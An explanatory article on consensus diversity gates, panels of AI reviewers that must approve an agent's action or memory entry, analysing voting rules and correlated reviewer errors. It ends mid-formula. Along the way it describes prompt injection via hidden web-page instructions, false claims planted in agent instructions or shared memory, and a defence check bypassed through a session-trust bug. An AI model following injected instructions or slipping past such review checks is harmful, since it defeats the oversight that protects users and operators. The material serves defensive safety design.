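# Consensus diversity gates: requiring independent AI agents to agree before an output is passed on

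## What is a consensus diversity gate?

A consensus diversity gate is a checkpoint in a system of AI agents that holds back one agent's output until a set number of other agents have approved it. The system's operator chooses those other agents to differ in model, provider or evidence. An AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model and uses tools to do things such as read logs, edit files and send commands to servers. Companies give such agents authority over live systems, where a bad command can do damage before a person has looked at it. The gate is similar to a rule that two people must sign a large cheque, but it also requires choosing signers who are unlikely to be fooled by the same forgery.

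An operations agent that looks after a company's cloud databases proposes to delete one of them, `orders-read-replica-01`. A read replica is a copy of a database that answers queries to reduce the load on the original. Three reviewers must judge the deletion before it runs. Three queries are still active on the replica, but one monitoring service wrongly reports none. This example is a benchmark task from the preprint *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026). The task counts a deletion as safe if no queries are active and the replica lags less than five seconds behind the original. The lag here is one second, so only the active queries make the deletion unsafe. The paper specifies the task but leaves runs with real models to later work, so the votes described below are illustrations.

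### From proposal to release

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, built a prototype gate for cloud operations. The agent first writes a proposal in a fixed form, stating what it wants to change, which operation it would use, and which conditions must still hold afterwards. It attaches the measurements and tool results it relied on. The fixed form is meant to have reviewers approve a specific change, because approving "clean up unused databases" does not approve any particular deletion.

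Software outside the proposing agent then chooses the reviewers, because an agent that picked its own could pick lenient ones, deliberately or by accident. A reviewer is any agent whose approval counts towards the gate. In the prototype, the reviewers are language models with roles such as security auditor or database administrator, but humans and fixed-rule checkers can also serve on a panel. If the prototype finds no panel that meets its diversity limits, it rejects or escalates the proposal.

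The reviewers judge separately. In the prototype, each reviewer works in its own sealed environment, with a read-only copy of the relevant system state and no network connection except to its language model. The replica task is stricter, because each reviewer sees the proposed deletion, a standard prompt and one package of evidence, and does not learn who the other reviewers are or what evidence they have. The reviewer then answers "approve" or "reject".

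The gate then counts the approvals. Under a k-of-n rule, the output passes if at least k of the n reviewers approve. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) treats the familiar voting rules as different choices of k. Unanimity is n-of-n, a majority of three is 2-of-3, and under 1-of-3 a single approval is enough. Some gates also weight the votes or give certain reviewers a veto.

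If the count reaches k, a separate component carries out the deletion. The reviewers hold no credentials for the database, so a malfunctioning reviewer can do no more than cast a bad vote. The prototype also ties each signed vote to the exact proposal and the current state of the system, so nobody can reuse last week's approval for today's deletion. If the count falls short, nothing runs, and the system can either stop there or escalate the proposal, for instance to a person. Escalation suits proposals that no reviewer could settle on the evidence supplied. In one of He and Yu's test scenarios, the proposal is to replace a database password, with no record of whether the programs that use it are ready for the new one. A careful reviewer should refuse or ask for more evidence, even though the change may turn out to be harmless.

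An output propagates when it enters another agent's input, enters a memory that several agents share, or leads to an action on a real system. The gate prevents this until the output is released. The replica case concerns an action, but the same procedure can hold back a research summary before another agent reads it.

Many agent systems already ask a second model to criticise the work of the first. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) notes that these designs don't settle when the critic's judgment is binding and when it is only advice. A gate settles this in advance. Even if the proposing agent disagrees with the reviewers, the replica stays up until k of them approve.

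### False approval and false rejection

A reviewer or a gate can fail in two ways. A false approval passes an output that is wrong or unsafe, such as the deletion of the busy replica. A false rejection blocks an output that is correct and safe. With three reviewers, there are four possible approval counts, from zero to three.

| Approvals out of three | Under 2-of-3 | Under 3-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
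| 3 | release | release |
| 2 | release | block |
| 1 | block | block |
| 0 | block | block |

The rules differ in only one row, where two reviewers approve and one objects. Suppose two reviewers believe the monitoring service's report of no queries, while the third sees live traffic and objects. The 2-of-3 rule lets the deletion of a replica in use go ahead, while the 3-of-3 rule blocks it. Now suppose that a week later the replica really is idle, and two reviewers approve but the third misreads an old log entry and objects. This time the 2-of-3 rule correctly allows the deletion, and the 3-of-3 rule blocks a sound proposal. The gate cannot distinguish the two cases by the vote count, which is two to one in both, so a stricter rule blocks every such proposal, whether good or bad.

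Li and Hai take this trade-off from the economists Sah and Stiglitz, who studied how organisations combine fallible judgments. Requiring unanimity reduces false acceptances but rejects more good proposals, and permissive rules do the reverse. Which rule is better depends partly on how much harm each mistake does. Deleting a busy replica interrupts whoever is using it, whereas keeping an idle one for another day costs a day's rent, which is a reason to use 3-of-3. In Li and Hai's model, increasing the harm from a false approval never makes a looser rule the better one.

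A gate's false approval rate is the share of unsafe proposals it approves, and its false rejection rate is the share of safe proposals it rejects, so the two do not add up to an overall error rate. He and Yu report both rates for their prototype, which they tested on scenarios generated from templates. With its vetoes on, the gate approved 0.3% of unsafe proposals and rejected 3.1% of safe ones. With the vetoes off, it approved 3.7% of unsafe proposals and rejected 2.6% of safe ones. Both changes are in the direction expected from the table, since a veto makes the rule stricter. The rise in false approvals is large, but the fall in false rejections is too small to treat as reliable, because the 95% interval around the 3.1% runs from 2.1% to 4.2%, which includes 2.6%. He and Yu call these comparisons preliminary.

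The trade-off holds for a fixed panel that has already voted. Better reviewers or better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once.

### Enough approvals, and from whom

"Consensus" means that the gate requires enough approvals, and "diversity" means that those approvals must come from reviewers who are unlikely to make the same mistakes. A panel can meet one requirement without the other. Three copies of one model under a 3-of-3 rule provide consensus but hardly any diversity. If three very different reviewers work under a 1-of-3 rule, the panel is diverse, but a bad output passes as soon as any one of them wrongly approves it.

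The top row of the table shows why diversity matters. When all three reviewers make the same mistake, the output passes under any k-of-n rule, even one that requires all three to agree. The remaining defence is to make unanimous mistakes rare.

Reviewers are diverse if they differ in ways an engineer can choose and see in a configuration file, such as their model, prompt or data source. Two reviewers are independent if one's error on a case gives no clue to whether the other also erred. Independence doesn't depend on skill, so two bad reviewers can be independent. Choosing diverse reviewers doesn't guarantee independence, but an engineer can measure it.

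In the replica example, three models from three companies could all reason correctly and still approve the deletion, because all three consult the monitoring service that wrongly reports no queries. Such a panel has what He and Yu call "nominal diversity", meaning differences in model, prompt or persona. They contrast this with separating the evidence itself. For example, a single model could judge the deletion in three separate runs, one using the monitoring service, one using a record of network traffic and one using the database's own list of open transactions. The false reading would then affect only one of the three votes, though a flaw in the model would still affect all of them.

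Different models may also share flaws. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* argues that systems built on nominally different models can still form a monoculture if the models were trained on similar data with similar techniques. Software engineers met a version of this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes will not coincide. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) cites Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written versions still failed together. It concludes that diversity may reduce shared errors, but that its effect needs to be measured in each case. That seems right, and it means that a gate can satisfy its own diversity rule and still pass a mistake that all its models make.

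### Repeated sampling, debate and distributed consensus

Several older techniques also collect agreement from more than one source, and people easily take them for the same thing.

Repeated sampling, also called self-consistency, asks one model the same question several times and keeps the most frequent answer. Because a language model's output varies between runs, this can filter out occasional errors, but it does little about mistakes the model makes every time. Li and Hai had 28 language models approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers, four times each, and estimated the correlation between the tendencies behind their votes, where 1 means perfect correlation. For repeated runs of the same model, the median was 1.00, and a majority of three runs was barely better than a single run. For pairs of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from families with different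 training lineages, the average was about 0.6. Mixing families therefore helps more than asking one model again, but the models are still far from independent. The estimates exclude pairs in which a model approved or rejected nearly everything, and they cover four benchmark tasks, none of which involved approving a change to a live system.

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two of three agents answer a math problem with 17 and the third gives the correct answer, 13. After they exchange reasoning, the two switch to 13. A 2-of-3 vote before the exchange would have settled on 17, so debate can help. But debate is meant to improve an answer, whereas in a gate the agents judge a proposal without changing it. Agents that have read one another's answers also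 no longer judge independently, and *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that debate made unanimous wrong answers more common. A debate also can't block an action by itself. As He and Yu note in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, it produces critique, but the software that guards the database needs something it can check before it lets a command run. A system could use a debate to draft the proposal and a gate to judge it.

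Classical distributed consensus also uses quorums and votes, but it does a different job from a consensus diversity gate. Protocols such as Paxos, Raft and PBFT let a group of machines agree on one sequence of commands, so that they all end up in the same state even if some crash or, in the case of PBFT, misbehave. The machines don't judge whether a command is a good idea, so they would agree on and carry out one that deletes the company's only usable backups. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can settle on a common number when none of them has any reason to prefer one number to another, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that an agent is a useful reviewer.

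This distinction has exceptions, since some consensus protocols do require a value to pass a validity check before the machines may adopt it. According to He and Yu's *The Honest Quorum Problem*, that works when every machine can compute the same check and get the same answer. The rule for the replica, which requires no active queries and a lag under five seconds, is such a check. If the company could trust its readings, it could apply the rule with a few lines of code instead of a panel of language models. The gate is for cases where nobody can write the check down completely, or where the readings it depends on may be wrong. Reviewers then have to use judgment, and they can all follow the voting procedure exactly and still approve a bad change. He and Yu call this the honest quorum problem, where "honest" means only that the reviewer obeyed the protocol.

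### Names in use

"Consensus diversity gate" is not a standard term, and a reader who searches for it will miss most of the relevant work. He and Yu use the terms "validator quorum" and "semantic quorum assurance", and in their other papers "multi-agent quorums", "threshold approvals" and "semantic certificates". Li and Hai write about "committees" of AI agents. Practitioners usually say something closer to "multi-model approval" or "multi-model consensus". Babenko uses the latter in *One model is a guess. Three that agree is a plan* to describe a plugin that sends questions to models from several companies.

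Similar terms also refer to different things. The "Approval Gate" in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses fixed rules to block some actions and allow others, and sends the rest to a human, with no panel of reviewers. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks*, use "Byzantine Consensus", a term from the PBFT tradition, to mean that more than two thirds of a group of agents reach the same answer. The "consensus-diversity tradeoff" of Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, concerns whether agents that talk to each other should all act alike, and doesn't involve holding back outputs for approval. In one of their simulations, drones that discussed where to go and then decided individually covered shifting disaster zones better than drones bound by a majority vote.

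## Which errors does the gate stop before they spread?

Agents in a shared system work from one another's output, so one agent's mistake can end up in the work of many. Suppose an agent that writes weekly cost reports misreads a dashboard and states that nobody uses `orders-read-replica-01` any more. A second agent, which plans savings, accepts this and lists the replica for removal. The system saves that plan in a memory that all the company's agents can search. A month later, an operations agent finds the entry and cites it as evidence in a proposal to delete the replica. The claim now appears in a report, a plan and a memory entry, although no agent has looked at the database since the misreading.

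*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, calls this failure a cascade. It argues that a system's resistance to cascades depends more on how its agents are connected than on how accurate each agent is.

### How far one false claim travels

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement in teams of three or four agents built with six open-source frameworks. They put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions. After each message they counted the agents whose output repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Some of the teams had an agent assigned as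 reviewer or quality checker, but assigning that role did not stop the notice from spreading.

These figures are close to a worst case, because developers train language models to follow their standing instructions. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final product in almost no runs in most settings, though the highest rate was 46.7%. When they presented the claim as company policy, it reached the final product in 85% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the rate was 32% to 52%. This large effect of framing is a reason to show reviewers the underlying evidence as well as the proposing agent's account of it.

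Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation like those for infectious diseases. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the false claim at round t. Let β be the chance that an agent relying on the claim passes it to a given reader in one round, and δ the chance that an agent drops the claim. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over the agents j whose output agent i reads. The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. For five agents that all read one another, the best fit to the spread of a meaningless codeword was β = 0.37. An agent that reads one colleague with the codeword then has a 37% chance of picking it up, and an agent that reads four has a chance of 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. The model counts the four exposures as four separate chances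 even if all four colleagues copied the codeword from the same place.

When few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that it will spread if β × ρ(A) is greater than δ. Here ρ(A), the spectral radius, is a number computed from the table of who reads whom. For a LangGraph team of one manager and three workers, ρ(A) is about 1.73. With the fitted values of β = 0.42 and δ = 0.08, β × ρ(A) is about 0.73, far above δ, so the claim spreads easily. The condition is less useful for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the agents before it. There ρ(A) is zero, so the condition predicts no spread, yet the planted notice reached 89% to 100% of agents in the two chain frameworks, because a chain can carry a mistake from one end to the other without feedback. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

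How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In CrewAI and LangGraph, workers communicate mainly through a manager agent. An error planted in the manager reached 100% of the team in both frameworks. An error planted in a worker reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because it could spread only if the manager adopted it. If such a team has only one gate, it should probably go on the manager's output.

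Later corrections leave more work to redo. When the researchers intervened at step 2, the team had produced one round of work containing the error, and by step 6 it had produced 3.9 rounds. This measure counts the work done before the correction, so it would rise with delay in almost any system, and it doesn't show that late corrections fail more often.

### Holding claims back

Xie and colleagues also built a defence, which they call a genealogy-based governance layer because it records where each claim came from. The software sits between the agents, splits every message into single claims, and compares each one with the claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns claims that contradict them to the sender, with the evidence against them. If a claim does neither, the layer checks it against outside sources or forwards it with a warning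 tag, depending on the setting.

The researchers tested the layer on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph by inserting false claims as messages. When agents instead reviewed their own messages before sending them, 32% of runs produced a final product free of the false claim. With the layer, this rose to 89% on the setting that used the fewest tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and 94% on the strictest setting. For each usable, uncontaminated result, these settings used about 1.7 and 4.5 times as many tokens as self-review, respectively.

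In a separate test, the researchers removed parts of the layer. With no defence, 2.2% of runs ended free of the false claim. When the layer screened claims but didn't block them, 3.1% did. This is good evidence for holding outputs back instead of just attaching warnings, but it doesn't show that diverse reviewers help, because the layer has no panel. A small language model compares the claims, and GPT-4o-mini checks the doubtful ones using a knowledge base that the researchers built.

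Blocking can also stop useful work. AGrail, an existing guardrail that the researchers adapted, replaces an entire message if it classifies the message as unsafe. It kept the false claim out of the final product in 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs ended with a product that was both uncontaminated and usable. With the governance layer's least resource-intensive setting, 88% did. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the layer removing single claims while the rest of the work continues, which suggests that a gate should check small, specific outputs where possible.

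*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a Gradient Institute report supported by the Australian government, describes six ways in which a system of agents inside one organisation can fail. One is "cascading reliability failure", in which other agents pass on and reinforce the errors of an agent whose competence is erratic. Another is "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating independently, which would defeat the purpose of a panel of reviewers. The report warns that safe individual agents don't guarantee a safe system, and it recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations. It leaves the choice of remedies to each organisation.

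OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance, released a list of the top ten risks for agent applications in December 2025. According to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), one entry covers a single error or false signal that spreads through linked agents and does more damage as it goes, and another covers attackers who corrupt an agent's long-term memory. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should assess cascading effects at the outset, along with an agent's autonomy and its links to other systems, according to JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)*. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations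 remain legally accountable for their agents' actions.

### What a gate can stop

A gate interrupts a cascade when its reviewers check a claim that the next agent would have accepted without checking. One agent's random error is the easiest to stop. If the cost agent misread a dashboard, reviewers who query the database themselves have no particular reason to make the same mistake, and the false report never enters the memory.

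A gate can also contain one compromised agent. Suppose a web page with hidden instructions leads the operations agent to propose sending customer records to an outside address. Reviewers who have not read the page can judge the proposal without being exposed to those instructions. If the attacker takes over a reviewer, that reviewer cannot release anything alone as long as the gate requires at least two approvals. Requiring unanimity protects strongly against unauthorized releases, but it lets one compromised reviewer block every proposal.

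Some harmful actions pass every ordinary check because the agent has permission to take them and states them correctly. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu describe an operator who proposes to expand the rights of a company's software deployment account from read-only inspection to writing in the production environment. The request is well formed, and the operator may well have the authority to make it, but the change breaks a boundary meant to keep two parts of the system apart. A permission check would miss this. A reviewer who understands the boundary's purpose could object, although in this example the panel approves the change.

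### What a gate lets through

A gate does not protect against a false premise that all its reviewers accept, such as the monitoring service's incorrect report that there were no queries. Cascades make reviewers more likely to accept the same false premise because they repeat one false claim, such as the cost agent's misreading, in several places where reviewers might look for confirmation.

The specification may also be wrong. He and Yu distinguish a proposal that satisfies the stated conditions from one that is safe to carry out. Meeting the conditions guarantees safety only if they cover everything that matters. The rule for the replica covers only active queries and lag. Suppose the company runs its accounts on that replica on the first of each month. On the last day of the month the replica is idle, the reviewers apply the rule correctly and approve the proposal, and the accounts fail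 the next day. Adding reviewers would not help if they were told to apply the same rule.

The system can also change after reviewers approve an action. Suppose three reviewers approve the deletion at 10:00 while the replica is idle, a reporting job connects at 10:02, and the deletion runs at 10:03. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu) describes a formal model in which each signed vote includes the system state it applies to. Software that carries out the deletion could compare that state with the current one and refuse if they differ. It would still miss changes that happen after the last check and changes to conditions that no one thought to record.

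Finally, an output can bypass the gate. An operations agent with its own database password can delete the replica without asking anybody. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a subtler case in *PerMIT* when they audited a benchmark for attacks on email assistants. One of the benchmark's defences was meant to block outgoing mail once the assistant had read untrusted mail. The rule was sound, but the software did not apply it after a mailbox search, which marked the session as untrusted in one place while the check on outgoing mail looked in another. With one model, two of twenty attacks succeeded in each of two memory set-ups, and in all four successful attacks the check had treated the session as trusted.

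### The honest quorum problem

In He and Yu's example of the deployment account, every reviewer proves its identity, receives the same request, answers in time and signs one vote. They all follow the rules and still approve an unsafe change. Classical theories of fault tolerance assume that faulty machines may do anything and that all other machines evaluate commands correctly. A language-model reviewer that obeys the protocol but misjudges the proposal fits neither group, and He and Yu call its misjudgment an epistemic fault. If the mistaken reviewers make different mistakes, with some abstaining and others objecting for bad reasons, a good proposal usually stalls. An unsafe output passes only when enough reviewers make the same mistake.

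He and Yu prove that no rule based on votes alone can exclude this, unless it assumes something about the reviewers' errors. Their argument compares a morning when the replica is idle with one when it is busy. On both mornings, the same reviewers receive the same evidence and cast the same votes, so a rule based only on votes and identities must give the same answer. If it ever releases a deletion on those votes, it also releases the unsafe one, and a rule that never releases anything is useless. The proof shows that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how common they are.

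Any guarantee therefore needs something besides the votes. He and Yu list four possibilities: a fixed check that always gives the right answer, a verifier that the operator can trust, evidence with an independent justification, or a known limit on how often reviewers wrongly approve together. As an example of the last, suppose that for any unsafe proposal, the chance that three or more of five reviewers wrongly approve it is at most 1%. A 3-of-5 rule then approves at most 1% of unsafe proposals. An operator would need test data to know that the 1% limit holds, and the data would have to cover the rare cases in which many reviewers fail at once.

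### Approving entries for a shared memory

A false entry in a shared memory can mislead every agent that later reads it, so memory is a natural place for a gate. Jiang and colleagues designed PerMIT mainly to stop attackers who plant instructions in the web pages, emails and files that agents read. PerMIT treats all such text as untrusted. The working agent receives only a reference to the text, and a second model without tools searches the text for it. Before the text itself can be used, a person or a language model accepts or rejects it at a confirmation gate, which displays the exact content, its source and the user's original instruction.

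Each acceptance also counts as an endorsement of the shared entry. An identity can endorse an entry only once. After N endorsements (10 in the main tests), the entry becomes "community-confirmed", and later users can rely on it without confirming it again. This resembles a k-of-n rule without a fixed n, since the reviewers are whichever users need the entry.

A qualifying rejection freezes an entry's promotion and starts a panel of the next 31 eligible users who need the entry. Twenty acceptances clear the entry, and twelve rejections remove it. A single rejection doesn't delete an entry, because attackers could then erase good knowledge by rejecting it.

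Jiang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that a poisoned entry becomes community-confirmed in one attempt. Let q be the chance that an honest reviewer catches the poison. In their main example the attacker controls two identities, one of which can sit on the panel. The limit is then

(1 − q)^(N − 2) + the probability that at least 19 of 30 honest panel members wrongly accept

The first term covers entries that no honest reviewer rejects, and the second covers entries that survive a dispute. With N = 10 and q = 0.6, the first is 0.4⁸, or 0.07%, and the second is 0.83%, for a total of 0.90%. Raising N to 14 almost eliminates the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the total is still 0.83%. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the total to about 0.02%. Once the quorum reaches a certain size, improving the reviewers reduces the total much more than adding reviewers does.

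A larger quorum helps when the starting point is very weak. Jiang and colleagues report that raising N from 3 to 14 lowers the limit by a factor of 58 and requires 0.64 extra approvals per user. That result assumes that reviewers outside the panel catch poison only 40% of the time. With N = 3 and two hostile identities, the attacker has to get past only one honest reviewer to win promotion, and the limit is about 61%, compared with about 1% when N = 14.

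The formula also assumes that each honest reviewer keeps at least the stated chance of catching the poison, whatever the others have done. If the eight honest reviewers in the first term always erred together, they would be no better than one reviewer, and that term would be 40% instead of 0.07%. When the researchers made the simulated verdicts more correlated, the risks of promoting poison and of evicting good entries both rose. They conclude that reviewers should come from diverse models and users.

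These findings come from formulas and simulations. The largest simulation ran five billion promotion attempts, and none of the nine attack strategies exceeded the calculated limit. In another, with 120 users and 122 entries, sharing endorsements saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%. The simulated reviewers were random draws with preset accuracy, not language models reading text, so the simulations test the protocol and its mathematics but can't show whether real reviewers catch 60% of poisoned entries.

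Jiang and colleagues also ran live tests, in which communities of 12 to 90 agents built shared knowledge for telecom support tasks. The researchers submitted 12 entries containing direct injections, and none became community-confirmed. This is encouraging, but with only 12 attempts, the true success rate of such injections could still be as high as about 22%. Within each community, a single model family explored the tasks, verified the entries and reviewed them, so the tests did not require agreement between different model families. The researchers leave attacks tailored to live verifiers to future work.

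The tests on individual users show more clearly what the confirmations contribute. On the email benchmark with four main models, no attacks succeeded when language models verified the requests. When the gate accepted every request, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so much of the protection came from keeping untrusted text away from the working agent. The verifiers also rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless requests, depending on the models.

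An endorsement in PerMIT means someone has authorised a piece of text for a particular use, not that the text is true. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a memory built this way may still contain inaccurate or hallucinated knowledge. The cost agent's mistake about the replica contains no hidden instruction, so a reviewer looking for injected text would have little reason to reject it. After ten endorsements, later users could rely on the mistaken claim without checking it.

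## How much does agreement prove when agents can share a mistake?

Three reviewers' approvals of an output count as three pieces of evidence only if the reviewers' errors are unrelated. That case is the simplest to calculate, and it gives a baseline for measuring how much shared mistakes weaken the evidence.

### Reviewers with unrelated errors

Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly approves 10% of bad outputs, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three approve a bad output is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so a 3-of-3 gate passes 0.1% of bad outputs. A 2-of-3 gate also passes the bad outputs that exactly two reviewers approve. Each of the three possible pairs has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, so the gate passes 2.8% of bad outputs in total.

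Suppose each reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs. All three approve a good output with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so the 3-of-3 gate blocks the other 14.3%. The 2-of-3 gate blocks a good output only when at least two reviewers object, which happens 0.7% of the time.

For any k-of-n rule, if each reviewer approves with probability a, the chance of release is

P(release) = Σ C(n, j) × aʲ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

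where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. Setting a to 0.10 gives the false approval rate, and setting it to 0.95 gives the share of good outputs that pass.

Under the formula, adding two reviewers to a 3-of-3 gate and allowing one objection would let fewer bad outputs through and block fewer good ones. The resulting 4-of-5 gate would pass 0.046% of bad outputs and block 2.3% of good ones.

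### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for counting votes. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as voters are added. If p is below one half, that chance falls toward 0.

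If voters make errors independently, the share of correct votes in a large group settles close to p, the probability that each voter is correct. When p is 0.9, about 90% of votes are correct, so a wrong majority is very unlikely. In smaller groups with the same p, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time with three voters, 0.86% with five and 0.27% with seven.

For a gate, the theorem's condition must hold separately for bad outputs and for good ones. If 5% of outputs are bad, a reviewer that approves everything is right 95% of the time, but a majority vote of such reviewers passes every bad output. The theorem is also about majority votes. A gate that requires unanimity blocks nearly everything once the panel is large enough.

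Condorcet's assumption of independence is the hardest one for a gate to meet, as the faulty monitoring service in the replica example shows.

### One cause that fools every reviewer

Suppose a common cause, such as a false reading, fools all three reviewers on 2% of bad outputs. Each reviewer still wrongly approves 10% of bad outputs overall, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would notice no change.

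Let c be the share of bad outputs on which the common cause operates, and let q be each reviewer's overall false approval rate. On the remaining bad outputs, the reviewers err independently at a rate r. Since the two kinds of error must add up to q,

c + (1 − c) × r = q

With c = 0.02 and q = 0.10, r is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8.2%. The chance that all n reviewers wrongly approve is then

c + (1 − c) × rⁿ

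For three reviewers this is 2% plus 0.05%, or about 2.05%, which is twenty times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first, so the false approval rate cannot fall below c. A looser k-of-n rule cannot go below c either.

| Rule | Bad outputs passed, independent errors | Bad outputs passed, 2% common cause | Good outputs blocked |
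|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 14.3% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 2.02% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 2.00% | 22.6% |

The last column assumes that false rejections stay independent. The common cause hurts the strictest rules most, because most of their apparent safety came from independence. It raises the false approval rate of the 2-of-3 rule by about 40% and multiplies the 5-of-5 rate by two thousand. With the common cause, going from three unanimous reviewers to five lowers the false approval rate by only 0.05 percentage points and blocks many more good outputs. Halving the common cause to 1%, with each reviewer's false approval rate still at 10%, would lower the 3-of-3 rate to about 1.1%.

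This is hard to see from the pairwise error correlation. Two of these reviewers err together on 2.65% of bad outputs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Dividing the difference by q × (1 − q), or 9%, gives a correlation of about 0.18. False approvals increase twentyfold even though 0.18 looks close to independence on a scale where 1 means that the reviewers always err together.

### How much to believe an approved output

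An operator wants to know how likely a released output is to be bad, which depends partly on how many bad outputs reach the gate. Suppose 100,000 outputs reach the gate and 5% of them are bad, so 5,000 are bad and 95,000 are good.

A single reviewer approves 500 of the bad outputs and 90,250 of the good ones, so 0.55% of what passes is bad. Three independent reviewers under a 3-of-3 rule pass 5 bad outputs and about 81,450 good ones, for a bad share of 0.006%. With the 2% common cause, they pass about 103 bad outputs and the same number of good ones, for a bad share of 0.13%. The gate still reduces the bad share by a factor of about 4 compared with a single reviewer, but the factor would be about 90 if the reviewers were independent.

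Under Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, one approval multiplies the odds that an output is good by 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. Two independent approvals multiply them by about 90, and three by about 857. Three approvals from the panel with the common cause multiply them by only about 42, so they are weaker evidence than two independent approvals.

Past a certain point, requiring more approvals makes agreement weaker evidence of quality. Adding a fourth reviewer and requiring all four to agree slightly raises the bad share of released outputs, from 0.126% to 0.129%. The fourth reviewer catches hardly any of the remaining bad outputs, because nearly all of them come from the common cause, but it still blocks 5% of the good outputs that would otherwise have passed.

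### Some cases are hard for everyone

Reviewers who share no data source and have never been in contact can still err on the same cases, simply because some cases are harder than others.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out at NASA for N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote on the result. They imagine picking programs at random from all those that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it. In a gate, θ(x) would be the share of possible reviewers that would wrongly approve case x.

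On one particular case, two reviewers picked separately err together with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives

P(both err) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is zero only when every case is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes reviewers err together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than the 0.25 that independence would give.

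With reviewers the gap can be much larger. Suppose 90% of bad outputs are easy to catch and each reviewer wrongly approves 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because the only sign of trouble is one line in a long log, and each reviewer wrongly approves 82% of those. The average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%, or 10%, as before. All three reviewers wrongly approve a bad output with probability

0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ ≈ 5.5%

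This is 55 times what the rate would be if the reviewers' errors were independent. If one reviewer errs, the case is probably hard, so the chance that a second reviewer also errs is 68%.

Hard cases affect voting differently from a common cause because each reviewer still has an 18% chance of catching one. A large enough panel would therefore catch most of them if every reviewer had to approve an output. Requiring ten reviewers to agree would let through 1.4% of bad outputs, but it would also block 40% of good ones at the earlier false rejection rate.

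Majority voting hardly helps. The majority is wrong on 9.3% of bad outputs with three reviewers and 9.6% with five. The rate approaches 10% as the panel grows, because most reviewers are wrong on hard cases and adding reviewers makes a wrong majority more likely on those cases. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply here, even though the average reviewer is right on 90% of bad outputs.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that majority voting does at least as well as a single version, on average, if no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail. An average failure rate below one half isn't enough. In one of their numerical examples, a program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model it takes seventeen. In another example, the failure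 rate never drops below 5 in a million, however many versions vote. In a third, it is lowest with seven versions and rises as more are added. They chose these patterns of difficulty for illustration because nobody had measured one at the time.

### Reviewers that find different cases hard

The picture improves if reviewers differ in which cases they find hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each case, θA and θB, and

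P(both err) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

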